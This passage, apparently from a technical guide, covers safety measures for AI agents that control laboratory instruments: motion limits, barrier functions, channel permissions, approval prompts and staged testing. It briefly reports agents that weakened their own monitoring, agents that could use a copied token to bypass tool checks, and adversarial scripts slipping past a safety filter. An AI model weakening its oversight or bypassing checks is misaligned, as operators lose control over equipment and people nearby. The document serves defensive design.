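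A tool server can catch many of the other problems. At startup, it can read the stage's limits, maximum speed, acceleration, offset and step size, compare them with values a person has reviewed, and refuse to move the stage if any differ. It should repeat the check after a restart or calibration.

A stage that ends up slightly outside a soft limit can also become stuck, because the motor record blocks motion when the measured position is out of range. For hardware limits, Granite Devices' *Fault limits tab* describes two motor drive settings. One disables the drive until somebody moves the axis back and clears the fault, which ensures that a person looks at the equipment. The other resists motion past the switch but allows the axis to back away, so an agent can recover from a harmless overrun.

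### Two axes and a forbidden corner

Suppose the stage moves along two axes, x and z, each 50 mm long, and an obstacle occupies the corner where x is above 40 mm and z is below 10 mm. That corner is 10 × 10 = 100 mm² out of 2,500 mm², or 4% of the area. Separate limits on each axis can't exclude only this corner. They have to exclude either every position with x above 40 mm or every position with z below 10 mm, and each option excludes 20% of the area.

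A tool can exclude only the corner with a rule that uses both coordinates:

```
if x > 40 and z < 10: refuse
```

But if the tool applies this rule only to the target, the stage can still hit the obstacle on the way. Consider a straight move from (35, 2) to (50, 20), where the first number is x:

| Point on the path | x (mm) | z (mm) | Inside the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 35 | 2 | No |
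| One quarter of the way | 38.75 | 6.5 | No |
| Two fifths of the way | 41 | 9.2 | Yes |
| Halfway | 42.5 | 11 | No |
| End | 50 | 20 | No |

The stage is inside the obstacle for only 2.6 mm of a 23.4 mm path. A program that checked only the two ends, the midpoint and the points a quarter of the way from each end would miss the collision. The tool should either calculate where the line crosses the obstacle's boundary or check points spaced much more closely than the width of the smallest obstacle.

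The stage may not follow a straight line. If software sends separate commands to two motors with the same speed and acceleration, both axes advance equally until the shorter move finishes. A straight line from (35, 4) to (45, 24) passes 4 mm above the corner of the obstacle, but with separate commands the stage reaches (40, 9) and hits the obstacle. The path check therefore has to use the motion that the controller will produce.

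A simple solution is to move one axis at a time. The stage can first rise from (35, 2) to (35, 20) and then cross to (50, 20). It has to return in the opposite order, since lowering z first would drive it into the obstacle. This path is 33 mm long instead of the direct 23.4 mm, which adds about a second, and the tool has to wait for each axis to stop before it starts the other.

### Collision models and path planning

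A typical robot arm has six joints, and its elbow can hit a shelf while the gripper is in open space, so limits on the gripper's position are not enough. A more general method uses a collision model, which represents every part of the arm and every nearby object as a shape, such as a box, a cylinder or a mesh of triangles. For any set of joint angles, a program can calculate where the arm's parts are and whether any of them overlap another shape.

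A path planner uses this test to find a route. One common method picks many random sets of joint angles, discards those that cause a collision, links the rest with short motions that it also tests, and returns a chain of these motions from the start to the goal. The same request may produce a different route each time, so a successful rehearsal is weak evidence that the next run will succeed unless the robot replays the same route. The route can also be longer than a person would expect, and an arm that swings widely may pull a cable missing from the model.

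*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) connects a planner like this to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Claude chooses an object and a few bounded values, such as the pouring angle, but never a coordinate or a path. A Model Context Protocol server checks the types and ranges of the arguments and confirms that the object exists in the modelled scene. The planner then works out the approach, grasp, lift and retreat, and replays the whole motion in the modelled scene. If it finds a collision or an unreachable position, the arm does not move and Claude receives a specific error.

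On a real arm, the system succeeded in up to 80% of trials on the pouring tasks, with ten trials per task, and in 90% of trials for picking up and placing an object. On the hardest pouring task, it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 10% for a fixed script. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and these figures measure completed tasks, not avoided collisions. The planner doesn't model the liquid, so the arm can still spill it on a path that passes every check.

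A collision check is only as accurate as its model of the scene. Hong and colleagues represent objects as cylinders, so a cup's handle would stick out of its cylinder. They calibrated the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot to within a centimetre and one to two degrees. An error of two degrees displaces an object half a metre from the camera by about 17 mm. The usual remedy is to enlarge every shape by at least the combined error, which makes narrow gaps unusable. In a cramped hutch, measuring the positions of fixed equipment more accurately may be the only way to leave the arm room to work.

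The model must also include whatever the robot is holding. If a 12 mm sample holder hangs below the stage in the two-axis example, the stage has to stay above 22 mm when x is above 40. Moving to (50, 20), which is safe for an empty stage, would drive the holder into the obstacle. RABIT, the rule checker for laboratory scripts, similarly failed to account for a vial in the gripper. Software can add the object's shape to the model of the arm when the gripper closes and remove it when the gripper opens, but the model will be wrong if the gripper fails to grasp the object or drops it.

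### Robots at beamlines

Brookhaven National Laboratory's paper *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* describes a small robot arm with a gripper and a depth camera at the lab's synchrotron in New York, the National Synchrotron Light Source II. Developers load models of sample holders and obstacles into ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, and work out the arm's motions in simulation. During an experiment, the control software, Bluesky, sends the robot a goal, and the robot reports back any obstacles and errors.

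The team placed brackets of samples on a table at various positions and heights. The camera found each bracket using markers similar to QR codes, so nobody had to type in coordinates. This removes one source of the errors that RABIT's testers deliberately introduced. The robot then moved samples 195 times overnight without an error, although the X-ray measurements were simulated.

That is a good result for a prototype, but a robot that failed once in every 100 moves would still have a 14% chance of such a night. According to the laboratory, robots that load protein crystals at synchrotrons routinely achieve 99.96% reliability, or about one failure in 2,500. Showing that the new robot matches that rate would take thousands of moves. Crystal-loading robots also handle one standard type of sample, while the new robot must handle powders, flat samples and batteries.

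*Extensible Robotic Beamline Scientist* is the developer's account of a related system, which has run at one beamline, with a pilot at another. The system loads a predefined model of each beamline's equipment and treats the equipment as obstacles. In one demonstration, the arm dropped samples onto a hot plate and the X-ray measurement started at once, so the data included the first moments of the reaction and nobody had to be near the beam.

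The arm can change grippers by itself, but its planning software reads the description of the robot only at startup. After a change, the system automatically restarts the software, which takes about 20 seconds. During that time, an agent with a separate route to the arm could still send a move, and any planning would use the length of the old gripper. The tool server should refuse all arm motion until the restart has finished and the gripper in the description matches the one on the arm.

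### Control barrier functions

The switch at 37 mm stops a slow stage as early as a fast one. A control barrier function can adjust the limit to the motion. Suppose s is the state of the equipment, u is the command, and the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u. An engineer chooses a function h(s) that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, the equipment can carry out at least one command that satisfies

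rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that always increases and equals zero when h is zero. The safety margin h may shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If every command satisfies this condition, equipment that starts in a safe state stays in one. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves this for a closely related kind of barrier function.

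A safety filter applies the condition to each command. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) defines the filter as finding the permitted command closest to the requested one. If the requested command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the single axis, let p be the position in millimetres and suppose that software commands the speed v directly. The safety margin is the distance to the detector, h = 42 − p, and it shrinks at the rate v. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes:

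v ≤ 2 × (42 − p)

| Position (mm) | Highest speed allowed (mm/s) | Result of a request for 10 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 10 mm/s |
| 37 | 10 | 10 mm/s |
| 40 | 4 | 4 mm/s |
| 41 | 2 | 2 mm/s |
| 42 | 0 | Stop |

The stage starts to slow at 37 mm and approaches the detector more and more slowly without reaching it. The factor of 2 suits this motor because slowing from 10 mm/s requires a deceleration of at most 2 × 10 = 20 mm/s², which is the most the motor can deliver. A factor of 4 would let the stage run at full speed until 39.5 mm, but it would then need a deceleration of 40 mm/s².

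The calculation ignores the 0.2-second delay, during which the stage can travel 2 mm beyond the last reading. Replacing 42 with 40 in the formula allows for this, since the detector is then never closer than the distance the filter uses.

It also treats the speed as something software can command exactly. If the command is an acceleration, the margin 42 − p no longer works, because its rate of change contains the speed but not the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the rate of change of h must depend directly on the command, and it points to more elaborate barrier functions for other cases. For our stage, a natural choice is to subtract the stopping distance:

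h = 42 − p − 0.2v − v² ÷ 40

When the stage is at 37 mm and moving at 10 mm/s, h is 0.5 mm, the same gap as with the switch. At 2 mm/s, h is 4.5 mm, so the stage can safely continue to 41.5 mm at that speed.

Sometimes no command the motor can carry out satisfies the condition. If the stage is already at 40 mm and moving at 10 mm/s, stopping within the remaining 2 mm requires a deceleration of at least 25 mm/s², even without a delay. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for ruling out such conflicts between safety conditions and motor limits in advance. The software also needs a fixed response, such as braking as hard as possible, in case a conflict still occurs.

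The guarantee for the single axis rests on several assumptions:

- The stage starts in a safe state, and every command passes through the filter.
- The position and speed readings are correct, apart from the known delay.
- The detector stays at 42 mm, and nothing else is in the way.
- The motor can always deliver 20 mm/s² of braking.

A control barrier function can still be useful when its assumptions are slightly violated. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which disturbed equipment stays within a set of states somewhat larger than the original one. In practice, this means placing the barrier some distance before the detector. A loose encoder or a detector moved by 10 mm is a larger violation, so the hardware switch is still necessary.

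Keeping the switch at 37 mm would remove the extra range that the filter provides. Two switches can restore most of it. The first, at 36 mm, makes the drive slow the stage to 1 mm/s, which it reaches by about 40.5 mm. The second, at 41 mm, stops the stage, which takes another 0.2 mm at that speed. The design depends on the first switch working, because a stage that reached 41 mm at full speed would hit the detector.

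The filter should run in the motion controller or another fast program, because a tool server that checks a move once cannot adjust the speed during the move. Like clamping, the filter changes the agent's request. A scan that slows from 10 to 4 mm/s near the detector exposes that part of the sample for 2.5 times as long, so the tool should report the change or refuse the scan.

### Safe-SDL

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes using control barrier functions throughout self-driving laboratories, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its design has three parts. An "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars, defines the conditions in which the system may work, such as temperature limits and areas that a robot must not enter. Barrier functions keep the equipment inside safe states while it runs, on dedicated hardware below the planning software. The third part is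 a protocol called CRUTD, which handles each operation in steps:

1. Create a request and log the reasons for it.
2. Read the sensors and lock the equipment.
3. Undergo a simulation of the whole operation.
4. Test the simulated path against the safety limits.
5. Do the operation, and abort if the readings differ too much from the prediction.

A final confirmation compares the result with the target and releases the locks. Because the simulation covers the path as well as the target, it should catch a collision like the one in the two-axis example if the obstacle is in the model. *Safe-SDL* also describes a chemical case in which an AI planner tried to inject a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, so the system rejected the command, and the planner changed it to a drop-by-drop addition over 30 minutes.

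There is little evidence for the complete design. *Safe-SDL* uses other researchers' benchmarks to argue that language models make unsafe laboratory decisions, and it interprets existing systems as examples of its principles. It does not measure how many collisions a barrier function prevents or how often one blocks a safe move, and it leaves deployment results to later versions. The benchmarks support the case for checks outside the model, but they don't test these particular checks.

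The design is also easier to apply to motion than to chemistry. A barrier function needs a model of how the equipment responds to commands. Two or three measured numbers are enough to model a stage, but the heat released by a new reaction may be what the experiment is meant to find out. *Safe-SDL* therefore recommends conservative assumptions for unfamiliar reactions. Its protocol calls for a rollback after a failure, which makes sense for a stage that can return to its last position but not for two liquids that have already mixed.

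### Crash sensors and slow approach

Some collisions will happen despite these checks. Science Jubilee's *Tool Crash Detection*, a guide for a laboratory robot that swaps its own tools, warns users that they will almost certainly crash it at some point. The guide lists ordinary causes, such as clicking the wrong button or leaving labware on the deck before homing.

Its crash sensor uses the joint that holds the tool. Metal balls on the tool rest against pins on the carriage and complete an electrical circuit. A hard enough push lifts a ball out of place and breaks the circuit, and the firmware then cuts power to the motors and resets the controller. In early tests, the sensor detected collisions in all three directions, but it has several limitations:

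- It sometimes triggers without a crash, although a tighter lock on the tool seems to reduce this.
- The firmware has to turn it off while the robot parks a tool.
- The developers have not tested it with the pipette or other tools that press on the deck.
- After a trigger, someone has to park the tool, clear the deck, home the machine and restart the experiment.

The developers also tried to detect crashes from the motor's electrical behaviour when it stalls, but could not get this to work. A third idea, a camera that recognises accidents, remains untested.

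A crash sensor acts only after contact, so it protects less at higher speeds. Our stage would push 4.5 mm further after a contact at 10 mm/s, but only about 0.2 mm at 1 mm/s. This is a reason to slow down wherever contact is likely, especially near a sample whose height is uncertain.

Suppose an agent needs to bring a probe into contact with a sample, and the estimated height of the surface could be wrong by 0.5 mm. A single tool could run the whole approach:

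1. Move at normal speed to 2 mm above the estimated surface.
2. Advance in steps of 0.1 mm at 0.5 mm/s, and read a force sensor after each step.
3. Stop when the force passes a threshold.
4. If there is no contact after 3 mm, withdraw and report that the surface was not found.

The real surface should be between 1.5 and 2.5 mm below the starting point of the slow approach, so a search of 3 mm is enough. Without the last step, a missing sample would let the probe continue until it hit the holder. The 30 steps take about 10 seconds if each reading takes 0.1 seconds. If the model had to choose every step and took 10 seconds each time, the approach would take five minutes, with many more chances for a mistake.

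### People in the workspace

At a beamline, a door interlock can keep people away from moving equipment, but many laboratory robots stand on open benches with people moving around them. One option there is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors such as laser scanners measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that person could reach it.

The required distance has to allow for the person's movement as well as the robot's:

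distance = walking speed × (delay + braking time) + robot's stopping distance + allowance

Safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The allowance covers measurement error and how far an arm could reach before the sensor detects it. In this table, the delay is 0.2 seconds, the allowance is 200 mm, and the robot arm brakes at 500 mm/s²:

| Equipment | Time to stop (s) | Distance the person walks (mm) | Stopping distance (mm) | Distance required (mm) |
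|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at 10 mm/s | 0.7 | 1,120 | 4.5 | about 1,320 |
| Robot arm at 250 mm/s | 0.7 | 1,120 | 112.5 | about 1,430 |
| Robot arm at 1,000 mm/s | 2.2 | 3,520 | 1,200 | 4,920 |

Slowing the arm from 1,000 to 250 mm/s lets people come about 3.5 metres closer. A common setup therefore has an outer zone where the robot slows down and an inner zone where it stops. The stage needs almost as much space as the slow arm, because the person's walking accounts for nearly all of the distance. For such a slow stage, a cover over the pinch point or a low force limit is usually more practical than a scanner.

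*Safe-SDL* cites a related rule from Safe-ROS, an architecture for robots in safety-critical work. If the robot detects an obstacle within a set radius, it must stop within a set time. A program can check that the control software obeys this rule for every possible sequence of inputs in a model of the system. This check does not cover a scanner that fails to detect someone behind a cabinet, or a radius too small for the robot's speed.

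The scanner and the program that stops the robot must meet the safety ratings for protecting people, and neither may depend on the agent. As with other interlocks, the agent should be able to read the state of each zone but not change the zone's size or speed limit.

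## Permissions and human approval

A motion limit applies to every command, regardless of who sent it. A laboratory also has to decide whose commands its instruments carry out, because a visiting scientist, a staff member and an agent shouldn't all have the same rights. The laboratory can settle most cases in advance with accounts and lists of permitted actions, but a person has to judge the rest.

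### Accounts and credentials

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use the login of whoever started it. The agent then has all of that person's rights. A beamline scientist who can recalibrate motors and raise soft limits passes both abilities to an agent that only has to take ten images. The control system's logs also can't show whether the scientist or the agent made a given write.

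If the agent has its own account, staff can give it only the rights its tasks need, a principle called least privilege. In any session, the agent should have only the rights that appear on all three of these lists:

session rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

Suppose a scientist may write to 40 channels, the agent's account may write to 12, and an imaging task needs three of those 12. The agent gets write access to only those three. If a visitor who may write to only two of the three starts the same task, the agent gets access to those two, and the harness should refuse the task at the start rather than let it fail halfway. Du and colleagues apply a similar rule to delegation between agents, which must not give the second agent extra permissions.

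Read and write permissions for files should also be separate. Du and colleagues suggest Bubblewrap, a Linux program that shows a process only selected parts of the file system. The agent can then read the experiment's input data but write only to designated scratch and output folders.

A password or access token works for any program that holds it. If the tool server's token is in a configuration file that the agent can open, the agent can copy it into a script and send commands that bypass the tool's checks. Du and colleagues therefore recommend keeping credentials in the service that uses them. For example, the agent asks the tool server for a scan, and the tool server logs in to the control system. OpenAI's October 2026 account of agents that weakened their own monitoring is another reason to keep agents from accessing permission settings.

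### How an EPICS gateway filters channels

Du and colleagues consider an EPICS gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing. Evans (2005), in *Gateway Users Guide*, explains how one works. The gateway acts as a server to the agent's computer and as a client to the device controllers. It usually has two network cards, so the agent's computer can be on a network with no direct connection to the controllers.

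When a program asks for a channel by name, the gateway compares the name with a list. If the name is on the list, the gateway opens its own connection to the controller and passes values along. Otherwise it replies that it has no such channel. A second file sets the rights for each group of channels. For the sample stage, the two files might contain:

```
stage\.RBV     ALLOW  AgentRead
stage\.HLM     ALLOW  AgentRead
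scan:start     ALLOW  AgentWrite

ASG(AgentRead)   { RULE(1,READ) }
ASG(AgentWrite)  { RULE(1,READ) RULE(1,WRITE,TRAPWRITE) }
```

The agent can read the stage's position (`RBV`) and its upper soft limit (`HLM`). It can write only to `scan:start`, a hypothetical channel that starts a tested scan. If staff have turned on write logging, `TRAPWRITE` makes the gateway record each write. The earlier two-line program, which raised the soft limit to 100 mm and then moved the stage, would fail at both lines.

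The names are patterns, so a short one can match more than its author intended. `stage.*` matches every field of the motor record, including the soft limits, the maximum speed and the offset. Putting it in the `AgentWrite` group would let the agent change all of them.

Some of the gateway's default behaviour fails open:

- If staff start the gateway without a list of names, it allows every channel.
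- If it can't read its rules after a change, it returns to the default rules and not to the previous ones.
- It publishes control channels of its own, including one that reloads the rules and one that shuts it down. The agent's list has to leave these out.

After every restart or rule change, staff should log in with the agent's account and confirm that a forbidden write fails.

The gateway can add to the controllers' restrictions but can't override them. Its lists cover channel names, users and computers but not values, so an agent allowed to write to a position channel can send 300 mm instead of 30 mm. The tool's range check and the soft limits still have to catch the wrong value.

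Gateways are familiar at synchrotrons. The Advanced Photon Source was running about 60 when Evans wrote the guide. Through them, office staff could only read the accelerator's values, while each experimental team could also write to its own equipment. An extra gateway for agents fits this pattern, and Du and colleagues note that it can log and rate-limit agents' traffic separately.

User names are a weaker basis for rules because in Channel Access, the older EPICS network protocol, a client program reports its own user name and can give a false one. *Secure integration of SLAC S3DF with EPICS control systems* (Williams and Zhou, 2025) describes a stronger method at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California. Each client proves its identity to a central service, which issues a certificate that the gateways check against centrally managed access groups. The certificates are short-lived,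 which limits how long a stolen one works.

### Lightfall's logins and confirmations

At the Advanced Light Source, Lightfall's agent acts under the login of the person using it. That person signs in through Keycloak, an open-source identity system, which issues a token containing their permissions. Only a staff token lets the agent set devices or abort scans. Lightfall checks the token in the interface that every program must use, so an outside script gets no more access than the agent in the chat window.

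An outside agent, such as Claude Code on a scientist's laptop, first has to ask for access. Lightfall shows the request to the user and rejects it if the user doesn't answer within a short time. If the user accepts, the agent receives the user's session tokens and keeps its access until the session ends. This is convenient, but it puts credentials on a computer where the agent may also have a shell. A token that had fewer rights and expired sooner would be safer.

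The operator must answer "yes" in the chat before the agent makes a large motor move or aborts and resets a scan. The distance of a move is easy to check, but it is only a rough measure of danger. If moves over 10 mm need approval and a detector sits at 42 mm, the agent can move the motor from 40 to 43 mm and hit the detector without asking, yet it must ask before a harmless move from 35 to 5 mm. If the threshold applies to each move separately, the agent can also move the motor 30 mm without approval by making four moves of 7.5 mm. Counting the total distance since the last approval would prevent this.

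Lightfall writes every tool call to the beamline logbook, with its parameters and the logged-in user's name. Pandolfi and colleagues keep the agent and its tools outside the safety system. They write that the confirmations and logs reduce operators' mistakes and show afterwards who did what, but "are not a primary safety mechanism". They say they have no tested policy yet for when the agent may act unattended.

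### How the ion-trap system authorises a script

A login covers everything its owner may do. The ion-trap system at Duke University and the University of Maryland instead authorises one call at a time. Wang and colleagues let their agent write any control script it likes, but a script runs only after these steps:

1. The agent submits the script through a tool call. Its connection leads only to a program called the safety filter.
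2. The filter searches the script for forbidden commands, such as those that start other programs on the computer.
3. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the devices. It lists every frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse that the script would produce.
4. The filter compares each operation with the operator's limits for that particular device. A single value outside its limits blocks the script.
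5. If the script uses a device that has no limits on file, or if the simulator is unavailable, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.
6. If every operation passes, the filter issues an authorisation token for those exact contents. The token works once and for no other call.
7. The tool server runs the script, and a log that nobody can edit records the decision.

The filter doesn't use a language model to make the decision, so misleading text in a script or an error message can't manipulate it into approving something.

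Actions that could cause irreversible damage need a token from a person. Switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions also needs one, because the trap loses all its ions and the laboratory has to reload it. An operator can approve a set number of uses of a call at once, such as 50, so that the agent doesn't have to ask each time. The token stays valid across sessions until somebody revokes it. Some instruments, such as a waveform generator that drives a magnetic coil, always need a person's token because the simulator has no model of them.

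The filter also stores approved scripts and skips the simulation if the agent submits an identical one. This saves time, but the filter doesn't detect changes to the limits. Suppose it approves a script that sets an amplitude of 0.7 under a limit of 0.8, and an operator then lowers the limit to 0.5. The old script can still run until the operator clears its stored approval. Storing a version number for the limits with each approval would prevent this, but scripts would need new simulations after every change. Wang and colleagues rejected re-simulating every script as too burdensome during routine tuning.

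Two devices are off limits to the agent. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The filter's configuration marks the valve as forbidden, so any script that operates it fails. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it. A mistake in the filter's configuration could expose the valve but not the oven.

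### What the ion-trap agent achieved

At Duke, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a full set of calibration routines for a trap that held one calcium ion and one molecular ion. The agent used lasers to cool two of the ions' shared vibrations to averages of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta, the smallest units of vibration. Operators supplied the hardware details, and they advised the agent in only one of the five stages, where they asked for more careful measurements and a faster sequence. The agent then cut the cooling time from 80 to 19 milliseconds.

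The agent then worked on cancelling magnetic noise from the 60 Hz mains supply. The correction extended the life of the ion's quantum signal from about 180 microseconds to about 1,480. The agent needed repeated advice because it kept adjusting the same two settings after this had stopped helping. When the team later asked the model the same technical questions separately, it answered them correctly.

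The Maryland team ran the same software on a second trap's control hardware, without ions, and tested it with 1,932 scripts, many of them adversarial. The filter blocked every direct request beyond a configured limit and approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. However, some scripts got through gaps that the team has not yet closed.

### Why one simulated measurement is not enough

A short loop shows why the filter rejects scripts that branch on a measurement:

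```
repeat:
    fire_laser_pulse()
until count_photons() < 5
```

In the simulation, the detector counts zero photons and the loop stops after one pulse. In the real trap, a bright ion might return 20 photons every time, and the laser would keep firing. If the equipment can take at most 100 pulses in a row, the simulated run stays far below that limit, but the real run would exceed it.

Let O(m) be the operations that a script carries out when its measurements give the results m. To certify the script, the filter would have to show that

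O(m) stays within the limits for every possible m

but the simulation covers only O(0), the case where every count is zero. Adding a simulation with a bright ion doesn't solve the problem, because that run never ends. The number of repeats depends on the measurements, so there is no fixed list of cases to work through.

A fixed maximum, such as "stop after 50 pulses", would let a reviewer calculate the worst case for this loop. Staff could also write and test the branching part and let the agent choose only the parameters. A limit in the device's controller avoids the problem because it applies to the pulses that actually occur.

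The restriction had little effect on Wang and colleagues' work because their calibration scripts all fix their operations before reading any measurement. The agent can still study the result of one script and then submit a new one, which goes through the filter again.

### What an approver needs to see

When software can't decide whether to allow an action, a person has to, and the approval prompt may contain all the information that person gets. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompt's contents matter by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an office agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file built from data that the user had told it not to share.

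| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

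Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether linking the facts helped further. After statistical adjustment, the plausible range for its effect runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the facts were linked.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on a single line, which may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A prompt to run `scan_7.py` at a beamline would be just as uninformative.

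Consider the crystal that can take 60 seconds of X-rays in total. If the agent wants another 10-second exposure, "Allow `expose_sample(10)`?" tells the scientist almost nothing. A better prompt would be:

```
Expose crystal_02 for 10 s.
Your instruction: "Quick survey only. Save this crystal for tonight."
Exposure used: 45 of 60 s. After this request: 55 of 60 s.
This cannot be undone.
Beam position: last checked 40 minutes ago.
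```

The request is within the limit, so the tool would not refuse it, but the scientist can see at once that it conflicts with the instruction. The line about undoing the action is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts should show whether people can recover from an action.

Every fact in the approval prompt should come from the tool's records or the instrument, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will also describe it wrongly. Hossain and colleagues' system builds its statements from recorded tool calls, never from the agent's account. The records can also be wrong, so the prompt shows how long ago the beam was checked.

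An approval can also become outdated. Suppose a scientist approves a move at 14:00, a colleague inserts the detector at 14:05, and the agent sends the command at 14:10. The command hasn't changed, even though the instrument's state has, so a token tied only to the command's contents is still valid. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a target, a change and the conditions under which the approval holds, and checking it again just before the action. They add that a remembered approval must never authorise a later action.

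### When people stop reading

In the interlock example, the agent sends 20,000 commands a year, of which two are dangerous. At 33 seconds each, a person would spend about 184 hours a year approving them all. Few people would stay attentive, so real approvers would probably miss a larger share of dangerous commands than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who did not know the odds and for whom half the requests, on average, were unsafe.

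At best, the volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, a risk reduction factor of about 4 (1 ÷ 0.242). With the short description, the factor was 1.8. Both are modest by the standards of equipment protection. An interlock that fails 0.5% of the time has a factor of 200. Results from office tasks are only a rough guide to instruments, but the gap is large enough that a laboratory shouldn't rely on approval to prevent physical damage.

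Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review contributed to 105 of these incidents, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically. Some users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A harness therefore shouldn't skip review of a request just because the user approved the previous 50.

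Standing permission rules worked poorly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

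The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when prompted. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show exactly why participants approved more, but it suggests that a laboratory should settle as many cases as it can with "allow" or "never".

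Approving a whole plan at once reduces the number of prompts while keeping the agent supervised. For a scan of 100 points, one decision takes about half a minute, while 100 separate decisions would take 55 minutes. This works only if code restricts the agent to the approved area, exposure and number of points, and requires the person's approval again before the agent can change them.

### Which actions justify a prompt

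If software can detect that an action is unsafe, it should block the action without asking for approval. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues' software blocked requests that it classified as violations or could not assess. For one model, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. The agent can take harmless or easily reversed actions without approval. Approval prompts are most useful for actions that staff can't undo and whose merits depend on information the software doesn't have.

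| Action | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a position | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Move the stage within a range that hardware protects | Allow | Staff can move it back |
| Scan a replaceable sample at 100 points | Ask once for the whole plan | The scientist can judge the plan as a whole |
| Use the last seconds of a unique crystal's exposure budget | Ask every time | It is irreversible, and its value depends on the experiment |
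| Switch off the field that holds the ions | Ask every time | The laboratory would have to reload the trap |
| Raise a soft limit or an exposure limit | Refuse | Staff should do this from their own accounts |

An agent that runs overnight may wait hours for someone to answer an approval request, so it should put the instrument in a safe state before it asks, for example by closing the shutter. If nobody answers in time, the harness should treat the request as refused and let the agent continue with work that needs no approval.

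A refusal also has to cover more than the exact command. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. On an instrument, if the scientist refuses a 10-second exposure of crystal_02, the tool server can block every further exposure of that crystal, including two 5-second exposures, until the scientist lifts the block.

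## Testing an agent before it controls the instrument

The checks, limits and permissions around an agent may contain mistakes, and nobody can predict every call the agent will make. A laboratory can find many of these problems cheaply by testing in stages, starting where a failure causes no damage. RABIT's developers tested in a simulator, on a low-cost testbed and in a real laboratory. An agent also needs a test of the tool code with no model attached and a period of supervised use.

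### Five stages

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code without a model | Missing range checks, checks that fail open, conflicts between simultaneous calls | Which calls a model will make, or whether the limits suit the equipment |
| Agent with a simulator | Wrong tools, steps in the wrong order, retries after a refusal | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as loose cables and air bubbles |
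| Agent with an inexpensive mock-up | Effects of real delays, lost motor steps, wrong coordinates | Faults in the real controller, sensors and wiring |
| Real instrument with harmless settings | Wrong offsets, limits and wiring | Damage that occurs only at full power or speed, or with a real sample |
| Supervised use | Requests and samples that nobody anticipated | Rare failures, and what happens when nobody is watching |

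Developers can test the tool code with a short script that sends calls straight to the tool server in place of the model. The script can try values just inside and just outside every limit, leave out arguments and send two calls at once. For the small example with one stage and one detector, it can try all 8,960 combinations of state and call. It should also make the checks fail, for instance by letting a sensor reading time out, because a tool that fails open behaves normally until a check fails. Developers can rerun the script after every code change.

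A simulator is most useful if it has the same software interface as the instrument, so the same agent can run on both. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, used such a simulator for ZEISS X-ray microscopes. Carnegie Mellon University's *Connecting autonomous laboratories to speed scientific advancement* describes a plan to build "digital twins", virtual copies of whole laboratories in which agents would practise before using the equipment. A simulated stage normally arrives wherever the software sends it, so developers have to program the faults they want to study, such as a motor that stalls at 22 mm while its step count indicates 30 mm.

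The mock-up can be a cheap motorised stage with a real limit switch and a foam block in place of the detector. If the agent starts a jog and the stop message arrives late, the stage runs into the foam.

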